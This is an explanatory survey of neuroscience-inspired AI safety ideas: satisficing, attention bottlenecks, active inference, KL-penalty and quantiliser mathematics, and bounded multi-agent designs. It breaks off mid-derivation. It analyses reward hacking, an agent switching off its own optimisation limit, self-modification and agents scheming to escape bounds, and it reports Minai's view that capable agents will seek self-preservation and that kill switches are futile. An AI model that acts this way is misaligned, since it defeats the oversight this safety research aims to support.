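# Brain-inspired limits, attention and uncertainty reduction as routes to safer AI

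## What researchers hope to borrow from the brain

NeuroAI is research that uses findings, data or methods from neuroscience to build or understand AI systems. For most of its history, it has been used to make machines more capable. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) traces the networks that recognise images back to Hubel and Wiesel's maps of the visual cortex. More recently, some neuroscientists and AI researchers have looked to the brain for ideas about safety, partly in features that look like shortcomings. A brain has little time to decide, room for only a few things at once, and an incomplete picture of its surroundings. Animals cope by settling for good enough, ignoring most of what reaches their senses, and checking what they are unsure of. Perhaps an artificial agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) with similar limits and habits would be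 easier to predict and steer than one that searches without restraint for the highest score.

### Predictability and steerability

Predictability is how well an observer can say in advance what an agent will do, including in unfamiliar situations. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that people want AI systems to produce results they could not produce themselves. An observer can predict such a system without foreseeing every step, as when a weak chess player expects to lose to a strong program but cannot predict its moves. For safety, the observer mainly needs to rule out harmful actions.

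Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) define this precisely in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer who has watched it elsewhere can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Even weak predictability can fail. In their example, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients, then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different internal models of the disease fit everything the observer has seen so far. Under the first, treatment A would give the desired result in 20% of the new patients and treatment B in 80%, while under the second the figures are 80% for A and 40% for B. The system will choose B if it has the first model and A if it has the second, and the observer could not tell which it has by watching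 it treat the original patients for longer.

Brain-like limits make this kind of prediction harder. Bellot and colleagues assume here that the agent picks whatever its own model ranks highest. An agent that settles for good enough might also pick something slightly worse, so the observer can exclude an action only if it falls short of the best by more than the agent will tolerate. The argument for limits relies on a different kind of prediction. An agent that does little optimising should stay close to some ordinary pattern of behaviour, which people can study directly.

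Steerability is how reliably people can change what an agent does or aims at. If a user changes the date of an event while a software assistant is halfway through sending invitations, a steerable assistant stops, takes the new instruction and does not return to the old one. An agent can be perfectly predictable and still very hard to steer, as a program that always disabled its own off switch would be. In practice, though, steering relies on prediction, because a supervisor who cannot foresee what an agent is about to do does not know when to step in. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* warns that putting a human in the loop may then create a false sense of security.

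### Three principles

Bounded rationality means choosing well given limited information, time and computation, instead of finding the best possible action. The idea comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, who used the word "satisficing" for accepting an option that is good enough. A visitor to a strange town satisfices when she walks into the first decent-looking restaurant without comparing every menu. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, which must continually decide how much computation, money and human attention to use in making a decision, and how much risk to accept. Referring a question to a human supervisor is then one more use of limited resources. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in a workshop report also titled *NeuroAI and Beyond*, recommend that a robot in a changing environment satisfice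 because the optimal answer takes too long to calculate.

The safety argument starts from the difficulty of specifying what one wants. Designers usually give an agent a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for their real aim. Suppose a cleaning robot earns points for how little dirt its camera detects. It can score well by sweeping, but even better by covering the lens. If the robot satisfices, meaning it stops searching once it finds an option that is good enough, it may settle on sweeping and never find the higher-scoring option. Theorists model this trade-off between reward and effort as expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the agent's base policy, which is its behaviour before any optimisation. The argument assumes that harmful options are harder to find than harmless ones. If the robot finds covering the lens first, satisficing offers no protection.

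Selective attention is the brain's way of prioritizing some signals over others when its processing capacity is limited. A guest at a noisy party follows one conversation and takes in very little of the rest. Researchers hope that a similar bottleneck would make an AI agent easier to monitor and control. This depends on capacity being so scarce that only a few things can influence the agent's next action. Anyone who can read the contents of the bottleneck could then predict much of what the agent will do next, and anyone who can change the contents could change the action.

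The word "attention" is confusing here because language models also have a mechanism by that name. Most of them use a network design called the transformer, which processes text as tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. Transformer attention weights and combines information from earlier positions in the input. It resembles attention in the brain. Zador and colleagues connect it with the cortical principle of giving resources to relevant inputs, and *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) likens it to covert attention, which is shifting focus without moving the eyes. In the standard design the weights add up to one, so a larger share for one token leaves less for the others.

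Transformers have no shortage of capacity comparable to the brain's, since they can compute a weight for every position. Zador and colleagues describe them as performing dense multiplications across billions of parameters at every step, whatever the input, and note that context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) have grown from thousands of tokens to millions. Some designs now skip part of this work to save money, which narrows the difference, but engineers can still often buy more capacity for a model, while a person can't add to their own. The safety argument for selective attention depends on limited capacity, so the presence of transformer attention in a model is not evidence that the model has the safety benefit.

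Uncertainty reduction draws on two related theories. Predictive coding holds that brain areas predict their inputs and pass on mainly the prediction errors. Active inference extends this idea to behaviour, holding that an agent uses both perception and action to make its predictions and observations agree. For example, someone coming downstairs in the dark expects one more step than there is and feels the error as a jolt, so the next night she turns on the light before she moves.

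Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, give a corresponding example for AI, an assistant that asks clarifying questions before it acts on a request. They derive this caution from expected free energy, a quantity that ranks plans by combining departure from preferred outcomes with expected uncertainty. In a new environment the uncertainty dominates at first, so the agent investigates before it pursues its goal. Researchers in the area disagree on the method. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) sets out to solve the problem of active inference by standard methods, without expected free energy.

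The neuroscience is also unsettled. Zador and colleagues call predictive coding influential but say the direct neurophysiological evidence for it is still contested. An idea that turns out to be wrong about brains can still be useful to engineers, but they can no longer argue that evolution has already tested it.

### The 2024 roadmap

These three principles are a small part of a larger programme. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) surveys how neuroscience might help, mainly with future autonomous agents. It divides technical safety into robustness, specification and assurance, following a scheme that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2018. Robustness concerns how an agent responds to unexpected inputs, and it includes exploring safely and keeping track of what the agent does not know. Specification concerns getting a system to do what people mean rather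 than what they literally say. Assurance, or oversight, is the ability to verify that a system works as intended, for example by examining its internal workings. The paper uses the label "simulation" for proposals that would reproduce a whole mind and so involve all three areas.

| Proposal | What it involves | Aspect of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Model the brain's sensory processing, find out what makes it robust, and build that into AI | Robustness |
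| Build embodied digital twins | Train models on brain activity and behaviour, then give them virtual bodies | Simulation |
| Build biophysically detailed models | Simulate brains from measurements of their wiring and activity | Simulation |
| Develop better cognitive architectures | Scale up models of the mind that reason with probabilities | Simulation, assurance |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Bring a model's internal representations closer to human ones | Specification, robustness |
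| Build an evolutionary curriculum | Retrace the sequence of tasks that natural evolution set | Specification |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | Work out what the brain's learning optimises | Specification |
| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Study AI networks with tools developed for brains | Assurance |

This scheme covers uncertainty under robustness and again under probabilistic architectures, but it has no entry for limited computation or selective attention. Someone could reject everything in the previous section and still want to fine-tune a model on brain recordings, or accept it all and not want to.

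The proposals also differ in how closely they would copy the brain. Mineault and colleagues sort them using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementation level concerns how its physical parts carry out that procedure. For the party guest, the problem is that there is more sound than the guest can process, the procedure is whatever rule picks one voice and suppresses the others, and the implementation is how neurons carry out that rule. Inferring loss functions belongs at the computational level, digital twins of sensory systems at the algorithmic level, and biophysical simulation at the implementation level. Under the same scheme, bounded rationality is mostly a claim about the problem that brains solve, while predictive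 coding is a claim about procedure.

Choosing a single level at which to copy the brain is risky. A detailed simulation would take many years and waste a great deal of computation, while a high-level copy might omit the details that make brains robust, and nobody can say in advance which details those are. Mineault and colleagues therefore recommend working on all the levels together. They prefer proposals that would improve safety without greatly raising capability. They describe many of the ideas as embryonic and note that much of the source material is in white papers and blog posts. They put sensory systems first because the work there is the most concrete.

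Mineault and colleagues propose copying only selected properties of the brain, chiefly the robustness of human perception and the capacity for cooperation and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want). Humans also wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, and the paper agrees that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce these faults along with the strengths. Copying one admirable person, such as Gandhi, would not solve the problem either, they argue, because great intelligence does not guarantee good conduct and even identical twins can lead very different lives.

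Selective copying works only if the brain's good properties can be separated from its bad ones, and bounded rationality shows why that is uncertain. Mineault and colleagues list among human flaws the heuristics and shortcuts that leave people open to manipulation. Those same shortcuts let people make decisions with little time and computation, so an AI designed to economize in the same way may also be open to manipulation.

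### Who wants to copy what

The neuroscientist Karl Friston, a co-author of *Possible Principles*, wants agents that use active inference throughout. In this framework, an agent's model of the world includes its preferences, because the model describes how things ought to go from the agent's point of view. Da Costa and colleagues propose that an AI system should infer people's models and act to fulfil those models. Conduct that would be very surprising under a person's model counts as misaligned.

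They acknowledge that the scheme is conceptual and needs agents that can represent others whose models differ from their own, a capability nobody had yet developed. They also warn that empathy alone does not make an agent benevolent, since a rival with a good model of someone can use it to deceive that person. Even a well-meaning agent might tell white lies. An earlier white paper, *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022), proposed using active inference more broadly, to build networks of natural and artificial intelligences that communicate with one another.

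Researchers can use active inference without believing that limits are useful. *Normative active inference* (2025) presents as an advantage of its approach that developers need only add guardrails on their agents' conduct, without limiting the agents' capacities.

The Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano (2019) proposes that the brain builds an internal model of its own attention, the attention schema, and that people's claims to be conscious draw on the information in that model. He had already offered the theory to engineers as a possible foundation for artificial consciousness in *The Attention Schema Theory* (2017). On safety, he argued in PRISM's podcast episode *Michael Graziano* that developers are currently building sociopathic machines, and that the ability to model themselves and other minds could make AI systems cooperative rather than merely compliant. In an essay quoted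 by Futurism, he described consciousness as one of the evolved traits that made humans a prosocial species. Engineers don't need to take a view on consciousness to test whether an attention schema improves cooperation.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who co-wrote the roadmap, suggests that social instincts could inspire work on alignment, the task of making AI systems act in keeping with human norms and preferences. In a personal statement in the report by Fellous and colleagues, he observes that social species cooperate and sometimes act selflessly, and that humans have harnessed those instincts through domestication. Zador and colleagues also draw on motor control. Reflexes in the spinal cord pull a hand away from pain without waiting for the cortex, which leaves the cortex free to plan. The researchers would build robots the same way, with formal safety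 guarantees in the lower layers and flexible learning above.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes focuses on the hypothalamus, brainstem and related regions that supply innate drives to the learning parts of the brain. He calls these regions the steering subsystem.

### Bounded alignment

In *Bounded Alignment*, the engineer Ali Minai (2025) applies to alignment Simon's idea of settling for a good enough decision instead of the best possible one. Minai gives up on perfect alignment and asks for an agent whose conduct is acceptable, if not ideal, to almost everyone it deals with or affects, almost all of the time. He holds that nobody can expect more from a generally intelligent agent, even in principle, and that the right comparison is with well-behaved people and trained animals.

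Minai contrasts a submissive agent, which would be obedient, reliable, honest and transparent, with one that can cope with the real world. He lists thirteen attributes that the second agent needs, including autonomy, creativity, its own motivation and lifelong learning. Even a robot waiter would need them all, he says, because no instruction covers everything that happens in a restaurant, and a waiter that needs constant approval is worse than useless. But the same attributes would allow the agent to deceive and disobey, and continual learning could erode the good behaviour built in at the factory. Minai concludes that no design can escape a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

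Minai's argument is weakest where it moves from the ability to do harm to a disposition to do it. A surgeon knows how to kill, but that knowledge doesn't put her patients in danger. Minai's argument from the complexity of the agent and its world is stronger. Values that emerge from experience can also change with experience, so no test before release can guarantee them. This supports the claim that certainty is out of reach, but it doesn't show how often such an agent would go wrong.

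The definition also counts how often an agent misbehaves and how many people mind, but not how bad the misbehaviour is. An agent that acts acceptably in 99.9% of a million decisions still makes a thousand unacceptable ones. Most of a dog's would be minor, such as chewing shoes, but a single one by a system that controls money or machinery could do more harm than all the others combined.

To achieve bounded alignment, Minai wants people and agents to be able to understand each other's minds, agents to have innate traits that limit or expose misalignment before it becomes dangerous, and ethical training to begin at the start of learning. He compares the usual practice of training a model on huge amounts of data and correcting its behaviour afterwards to civilising an adult raised by wolves. He thinks the roadmap deserves serious consideration but finds its methods "rather ambitious" for the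 current state of neuroscience and machine learning. He would borrow from the brain more abstractly, and also draw lessons from evolution and child development.

Unlike the advocates of limited optimisation, Minai expects capable agents to have their own drives, including self-preservation, and he regards kill switches as counterproductive and futile. He uses "steerability" to mean corrigibility, which he describes as tolerance for instruction and correction. He concedes that if agents become much more intelligent than people, people may be no more able to constrain them than chimpanzees are to constrain humans.

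## The mathematical case for limiting optimisation

To make the case for satisficing mathematically, theorists need a measure of how hard an agent has optimised. They usually compare the agent's behaviour with its base policy and penalise the difference.

### Utility minus the cost of departure

Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, set out a widely used version. Write p0(a) for the probability that the base policy takes action a, p(a) for the probability after optimising, and U(a) for the action's utility, which in a safety problem is the proxy reward. The agent chooses p to maximise

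expected utility − (1/β) × KL(p‖p0).

The KL divergence is the sum, over all actions, of p(a) log(p(a)/p0(a)). It is zero when the agent behaves exactly like its base policy, and it grows as the agent shifts probability towards actions that the base policy rarely takes. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and each nat subtracts 1/β units of utility from the agent's objective.

The solution takes only a few lines. Define a candidate policy p\*(a) = p0(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z, where Z is the sum of p0(a) exp(βU(a)) over all actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives U(a) = (1/β) [log(p\*(a)/p0(a)) + log Z]. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

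(1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(p‖p\*).

The first term does not depend on the agent's choice. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p\*, so the agent does best by choosing p\*. This policy gives each action its base probability multiplied by exp(βU(a)), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

At β = 0, every multiplier is 1 and the agent follows its base policy. As β goes to infinity, all the probability moves to the action with the highest utility, and the agent becomes the perfect maximiser of classical decision theory. It can still only choose among actions that the base policy sometimes takes, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

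Ortega and Braun justify this measure of departure by assuming that a decision-maker gives more probability to what it prefers and that gains in utility add up over successive choices. Probabilities of successive choices multiply, and the logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so utility gains must be proportional to the logarithm of probability. They also compare narrowing a spread of possible actions down to a few with squeezing a gas into a smaller box, which takes work proportional to the logarithm of the compression.

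The analogy does not show that a real computer expends resources on its decisions at this rate. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) uses the same equations to model economic choice, but notes that they borrow only the mathematical form of thermodynamics and involve no literal temperature. It also shows that a fixed cap on the KL divergence leads to the same exponential policy as a penalty, with the size of the cap determining β. A designer can therefore treat the limit as either a penalty or a cap.

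### A worked example

Suppose an agent has three actions. Its base policy takes an ordinary action with probability 0.9, a good one with probability 0.099 and a harmful exploit with probability 0.001. Their proxy utilities are 1, 2 and 10 respectively. The exploit scores highest because its proxy utility is wrong, just as the cleaning robot's dirt count is wrong when something covers the lens.

| Policy | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Expected proxy utility | KL from p0 (nats) |
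|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy (β = 0) | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 1.11 | 0 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.780 | 0.142 | 0.078 | 1.84 | 0.28 |
| β = 1 | 0.097 | 0.029 | 0.874 | 8.89 | 5.67 |
| β → infinity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 6.91 |
| Quantiliser, f = 0.1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.08 | 2.30 |

At β = 0.5 the agent behaves much like its base policy, although it takes the exploit 78 times as often. At β = 1 it takes the exploit most of the time. The change is abrupt because the odds of the exploit against the ordinary action are (0.001/0.9) × exp(9β), so moving from 0.5 to 1 multiplies them by about 90. A designer who tested the agent at β = 0.5 would have little warning of how it behaves at β = 1.

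No value of β makes the good action likely, either. Its probability peaks at about 0.14, near β = 0.53, and then falls as the exploit becomes more likely. The penalty makes the agent more cautious about all unusual actions, whether they are good or bad.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor (2016) proposed a different limit in *Quantilizers*. A quantiliser ranks actions by utility, keeps the top fraction f of the base policy's probability, and picks an action at random in proportion to its probability within that fraction. In the example, the top tenth contains 0.001 of probability from the exploit and 0.099 from the good action. Dividing both by 0.1 gives the exploit a probability of 0.01 and the good action 0.99.

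Taylor's guarantee concerns harm that the designer can't identify in advance. Let h(a) be the harm that action a does, and suppose it is never negative. Write q for the quantiliser's policy. Every action inside the top fraction has probability p0(a)/f, actions outside it have probability zero, and an action on the boundary gets something in between. So q(a) ≤ p0(a)/f for every action. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

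expected harm under q ≤ (1/f) × expected harm under p0.

The proof requires h(a) to be non-negative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. It doesn't require knowing which actions are harmful. If the exploit does 100 units of damage and the other actions do none, expected damage is 0.1 under the base policy and 1 under the quantiliser, which is exactly the tenfold increase the bound allows.

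A quantiliser also has the highest expected utility of any policy that meets this guarantee. If a policy took some action more than 1/f times as often as the base policy, the bound would fail if all the harm lay in that action. To meet the guarantee whatever the harm turns out to be, a policy must therefore take each action a with probability at most p0(a)/f. Expected utility is highest when the top-ranked actions get as much probability as this limit allows, which is how a quantiliser assigns it.

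The quantiliser in the table has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the base policy, about eight times that of the β = 0.5 agent, yet it takes the exploit about an eighth as often. An exponential policy with the same divergence would take the exploit with probability 0.43. KL divergence is an average, so an agent can stay within a KL budget while making one rare action hundreds of times more likely. The quantiliser limits each action separately. This also makes it predictable in a simple way, because an observer who knows the base policy knows that no action has become more than ten times as likely.

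Lowering f makes the agent more selective, but it also makes the agent take the exploit more often, a tenth of the time with f = 0.01 and every time with f = 0.001. The guarantee also weakens if the agent quantilises at each step of a long task. When harm depends on a combination of choices, the factor can be as large as 1/f raised to the power of the number of steps, which for f = 0.1 is 1,000 after three steps. Quantilising over whole plans avoids this, but then the designer needs a base policy for whole plans.

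### Limits as a hedge

The KL penalty also has an interpretation more closely related to safety. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) proves that the penalised agent acts as if it were playing against an imaginary adversary. The adversary can subtract from the utility of any action, but incurs a penalty that rises exponentially with the amount subtracted. The adversary's best strategy is to adjust the utilities until the agent is indifferent among all its actions.

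In the worked example at β = 0.5, the adversary takes about 8.7 points off the exploit and 0.7 off the good action, and gives the ordinary action a small bonus, which leaves all three worth about 1.3. The agent therefore behaves like someone who suspects that the exploit's score of 10 is mostly an error. But if the exploit's true value were −1,000, a hedge against an error of 8.7 points would be far too small. A KL penalty protects best against moderate errors in the proxy, but the worst accidents may come from large ones.

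*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) uses this result in a broader argument that AI developers are wrong to treat the limitations of agents "as problems to be overcome rather than features to be engineered". It defines an agent as bounded with respect to a set of goals if something about its information, design, resources or permitted actions prevents it from achieving them all perfectly, or from optimising them without cost. A calculator is effectively perfect at arithmetic but cannot prove theorems, so it is bounded with respect to mathematics as a whole. Bounds can be hard, such as a ban on outside communication, or soft, such as a penalty on impact.

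They would build large systems from many such agents, each with a narrow job and a clear record of what it can see and do. They argue that a single general-purpose agent needs enough planning ability, knowledge and tool access for its hardest task, and so brings more than is safe to all its other tasks. A planner, a coder and a checker could each stay below the level at which they become dangerous. People could inspect the messages between them and cut off an agent that misbehaved. An office assistant built this way would not give one agent private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted access to the outside world all at once, because a malicious page could then extract the data.

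The claims about interpretation and steering are plausible for agents that are narrow, but they depend on the danger lying in a single ability that designers can cap. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that several modest abilities may be dangerous in combination, and that persuasion or strategic planning may be necessary for useful work as well as for misuse. They would separate the parts of a harmful act, so that the agent that proposes an action cannot also approve it. They also recognise that an orchestrator (the agent that assigns the work) could become a new all-powerful agent, and they would restrict it too.

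Redundancy helps only if the agents fail independently. Three checkers that each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a thousand if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten if they are copies of the same model. Hyland and colleagues list shared training data and common tools among the things that could make agents fail together. They rely on analogies with cells, firms and markets, which show that limited parts can form a capable whole. But firms and markets also produce fraud and crashes, so the analogies do not show whether the whole will be safe.

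### Several bounded agents together

A system of limited agents needs its own theory, because each agent's best choice depends on what the others do. *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent's preferences as a probability distribution over how events might unfold, weighted towards the outcomes it likes. The agent acts to reduce the divergence between what it expects and this distribution. The single-agent objective above has the same form, because maximising it means minimising the KL divergence from p\*, which combines the base policy with the agent's preferences. Active inference uses a closely related quantity.

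A free-energy equilibrium is a set of policies in which each agent minimises its own free energy given what the others do. *Free-Energy Equilibria* allows the agents to differ in how rational they are and to hold wrong models of the world. It proposes studying cooperation by comparing these equilibria with what the agents would do if they minimised their free energy jointly.

Limiting optimisation can change the outcome of a game. Suppose two agents each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and the other agent earns nothing. Defecting earns an agent 1 more point whatever the other does, so two perfect maximisers both defect, and each earns 1 instead of 3. Now suppose each agent is a limited optimiser with a base policy that defects one time in ten. Each then defects with probability 0.23 at β = 1 and 0.94 at β = 5. The limit preserves cooperation here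 because the base policy was cooperative, and it would preserve defection if the base policy defected nine times in ten.

Games with several equilibria are harder. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) points out that agents who reach a free-energy equilibrium may settle into one where a few of them control the others. Which equilibrium they reach depends on where they start and how they learn. The earlier *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) avoids this problem by giving all agents the same aim. It gives each agent its own β and subtracts a penalty for each agent's information processing from one shared utility. Agents from different companies will rarely share a utility, so limiting each agent does not amount to limiting what they do together.

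### Harm in the base policy

All of these guarantees are relative to the base policy. Suppose the base policy took the exploit one time in ten instead of one in a thousand, with the extra probability coming from the ordinary action. The quantiliser with f = 0.1 would then take the exploit every time, and the β = 0.5 agent would take it 90% of the time. The theorem would still hold, but it would only limit the quantiliser's expected harm to ten times the base policy's, which would already be large.

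The same is true of steerability. If the base policy obeys an instruction to stop 999 times in 1,000, a quantiliser with f = 0.1 will disobey at most 1% of the time. Neither kind of limit will make the agent obey such instructions if the base policy ignores them.

Defenders of limited optimisation can reply that testers can sample actions from a base policy before anyone optimises it and count the harmful ones. If 3,000 samples in a row are harmless, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful actions is below about one in 1,000, and a quantiliser with f = 0.1 would then keep the rate below one in 100. This isn't enough for a rare catastrophe, because showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million harmless samples. The result also holds only for the kinds of situation that the testers sampled, and a base policy that imitates careful people in familiar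 situations may act quite differently in unfamiliar ones.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In the worked example, the proxy was wrong about one action by a fixed amount. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied errors that vary in size, where very large errors are rare but possible. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their result depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger.

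Suppose that, under the base policy, the proxy overrates an action by more than t points with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. Errors above a million points then occur once in a trillion actions. Consider an agent that follows its base policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise picks an action overrated by more than a million points. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.02 nats, less than a tenth of the β = 0.5 agent's in the worked example, yet its average proxy reward rises by about 2,000 points. If the errors are unrelated to the actions' real value, the average real value does not rise at all.

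The agent can raise the proxy reward without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, by choosing more extreme overrated actions less often. No KL penalty is strong enough to prevent this. The formula for the exponential policy also fails, because the sum Z is infinite for every β above zero.

The KL penalty works much better when errors have light tails. If the probability of an error above t were exp(−t), no policy within the same 0.02 nats could raise the average error by more than about 0.2 points. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of an action's real value, relaxing the penalty improves the real outcome. They also measured several reward models (the networks that score a language model's answers during training) and found errors consistent with light tails, but warned that future sources of reward might differ.

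Designers could also cap the proxy reward to rule out infinite scores. That removes the extreme result but not the underlying problem, since the agent in the worked example still went wrong at β = 1 even though utilities never exceeded 10. A quantiliser works better because it limits the probability of each action, however large the proxy's errors are. With f = 0.1, an action that occurs once in a trillion times under the base policy occurs at most once in 100 billion times. Even this could be too often if the action would do enough damage.

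### Agents that change themselves

The discussion so far has assumed that the limit stays in place while the agent acts, but a capable agent might be able to alter its own code or influence the people who maintain it. Earlier theory suggested that the ability to self-modify is harmless for a perfectly rational agent, because it would refuse any change that made its future self pursue its present goals less well. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) found in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that this does not hold for bounded agents.

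The paper compares four imperfections in agents that can modify themselves. Misalignment can grow exponentially if the agent sometimes chooses an action that is not the best. It does not grow over time if the agent instead has goals that differ slightly from human values, an inaccurate model of its environment, or the wrong discount rate for the future. This is a problem for the safety argument, because satisficing recommends accepting less than the best.

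Discounting can let a small tolerance grow into a large loss. Take an agent that values each year's results at 90% of the previous year's and accepts any choice that loses no more than 1 point in today's terms. It would accept a change to itself that loses 1.11 points next year, or 8.2 points in 20 years, because the discounted loss is still only 1 point. This exponential growth is a worst case. It happens only if harmful modifications are available and the agent chooses them over other acceptable options. A designer can reduce the danger by making self-modification rare in the base policy or by blocking it altogether, though indirect routes to it are difficult to block.

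An agent may also have a positive reason to remove its limits. Suppose the worked example has a fourth action that switches off the penalty, and the base policy takes it once in a million times. The action scores nothing immediately, but without the penalty the agent will take the exploit in each of the next five decisions and score 50 in total. If the penalty stays on, those five decisions are worth about 9.2. An agent with β = 0.5 that counts these future scores in its utility will switch off the penalty with probability 0.997.

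The result changes if the agent also counts the future penalties for departing from its base policy. At β = 0.5, always taking the exploit earns 10 points per decision but incurs a KL penalty of 13.8, for a net loss of 3.8. Keeping the limit is worth 1.3 by the same calculation, so the agent has good reason to keep it. This incentive depends on whether the penalty is part of the agent's goal or an obstacle that someone has placed in its way. A quantiliser gives some protection even if the agent treats the limit as an obstacle, since with f = 0.1 it would switch off its limit at most once in 100,000 decisions. This calculation assumes that the limit applies to the whole plan and that no sequence of harmless-looking steps would also switch it off.

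*Bounded AI might be viable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks the harder question of whether people could keep an AI system's impact bounded and interruptible even while the system schemes to free itself. That would require security measures outside the agent, which the mathematics of choice does not provide. A commenter on the post argued that even if the leading laboratories accepted limits, many other developers would eventually be able to build systems without them, a problem that no design for a single agent can solve.

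### Computing time is a different limit

A KL penalty and a limit on thinking are different constraints, although both are called bounded rationality. They do coincide for an agent that searches by drawing actions at random from its base policy and taking the best one it has seen. With time for 10 draws, this agent has about a 1% chance of finding the exploit, the same as the quantiliser. With 1,000 draws the chance is 63%, so less time means less departure from the base policy.

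Most capable agents search more cleverly than this and do much of their computation before they face the decision. A network that learned the exploit in training can carry it out in a single step, departing from the base policy by 6.91 nats in almost no time. Another agent might spend an hour comparing plans and then choose the ordinary action. Hyland and colleagues illustrate the difference with two chess programs. One looks up stored positions and gains nothing from extra time, while the other searches ahead and improves with more time. They therefore list planning budgets and regularisation (penalties such as the KL term) as bounds on different parts of an agent.

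A time limit is easier to enforce than a KL limit. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* describes how operating systems already limit programs' resources from outside, without reference to what a program is for. A KL limit requires someone to know the base policy and calculate how far the agent has moved from it, which is hard when an action is a plan with thousands of steps. But a time limit guarantees nothing about which actions the agent will choose. For example, a robot with only a second to decide may have time to find the fastest route across a room but not to check whether someone is standing in the way. Hyland and colleagues leave open whether an agent with a restricted planning depth would compensate with other resources, such as memory or tools. They also note that an agent with too little foresight may follow a disastrous short-sighted policy on a long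 task.

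## The mathematical case for agents that reduce uncertainty

An agent can stay close to its base policy and still act on a false belief. Active inference addresses this by having the agent find out what it doesn't know before it commits to a course of action. The theory uses variational free energy to score the agent's beliefs about what it has observed, and expected free energy to score its plans.

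### Variational free energy

Suppose an agent makes an observation o and wants to know the hidden state s that produced it. Its model p(o, s) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and q(s) is its current belief about the state. The variational free energy F of that belief is the sum, over all states, of q(s) log(q(s)/p(o, s)). Since p(o, s) equals p(s|o) times p(o), this is the same as

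F = KL(q(s)‖p(s|o)) − log p(o).

The last part, −log p(o), is the surprisal, which is large when the model gave the observation a low probability. Changing the belief q does not affect the surprisal of an observation already made, so it can lower F only by shrinking the KL divergence. This brings q closer to p(s|o), the updated belief given by Bayes' rule.

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) gives the example of a medical test for a disease that one person in 100 has. The test detects 95% of cases but also flags 15% of healthy people. Under this model, a positive result has a probability of 0.158 and therefore a surprisal of 1.85 nats. If a doctor concludes that a patient with a positive result is 95% likely to be ill, that belief has a free energy of 4.32 nats. At 50%, the free energy is 2.59 nats, and at the correct figure of 6% it reaches its minimum of 1.85 nats,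 which equals the surprisal.

With only two states, the doctor could use Bayes' rule directly. But as de Vries points out, a model with 80 unknown quantities, each with 10 possible values, has 10⁸⁰ combinations to add up. An agent can instead search a simpler family of beliefs for the one with the lowest free energy.

This makes the calculation tractable, but it can also make the agent overconfident. Suppose the evidence leaves two very different explanations equally likely, and the agent can only represent beliefs with a single peak. If the explanations are precise and far apart, the best available belief will usually cover one and ignore the other. This raises free energy by only 0.69 nats, yet it leaves the agent certain of an explanation that has a 50% chance of being right.

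Beliefs also improve only relative to the model. If the disease actually affects 20% of this doctor's patients, the right answer is 61%, and minimising free energy under the old model will never produce it.

An agent can also reduce surprisal by acting, for example by switching on the heater when it predicts a warm room and feels cold. Active inference treats preferences as predictions that the agent holds on to, so the agent acts to fulfil them instead of revising them.

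### Expected free energy

When an agent evaluates a plan, it hasn't yet seen the results, so it has to work with predictions. Write q(o|π) for the outcomes it predicts under plan π, and p̂(o) for its preferred outcomes, meaning how often it would like each one to occur. The expected free energy is

G(π) = KL(q(o|π)‖p̂(o)) + expected entropy of o given s.

The KL divergence is the risk, and it is zero when the agent predicts exactly the mix of outcomes it prefers. The second part is the ambiguity. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so ambiguity is high when observations would be noisy even if the agent knew the true state, as when it looks through a fogged window.

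Expected free energy also splits another way. The risk equals minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, minus the expected value of log p̂(o). Some of the entropy of the predicted outcomes is noise, which the ambiguity term cancels. The remainder comes from not knowing the state, and it equals the amount that the agent expects to learn about the state from its observations. So

G(π) = −expected log p̂(o) − expected information gain.

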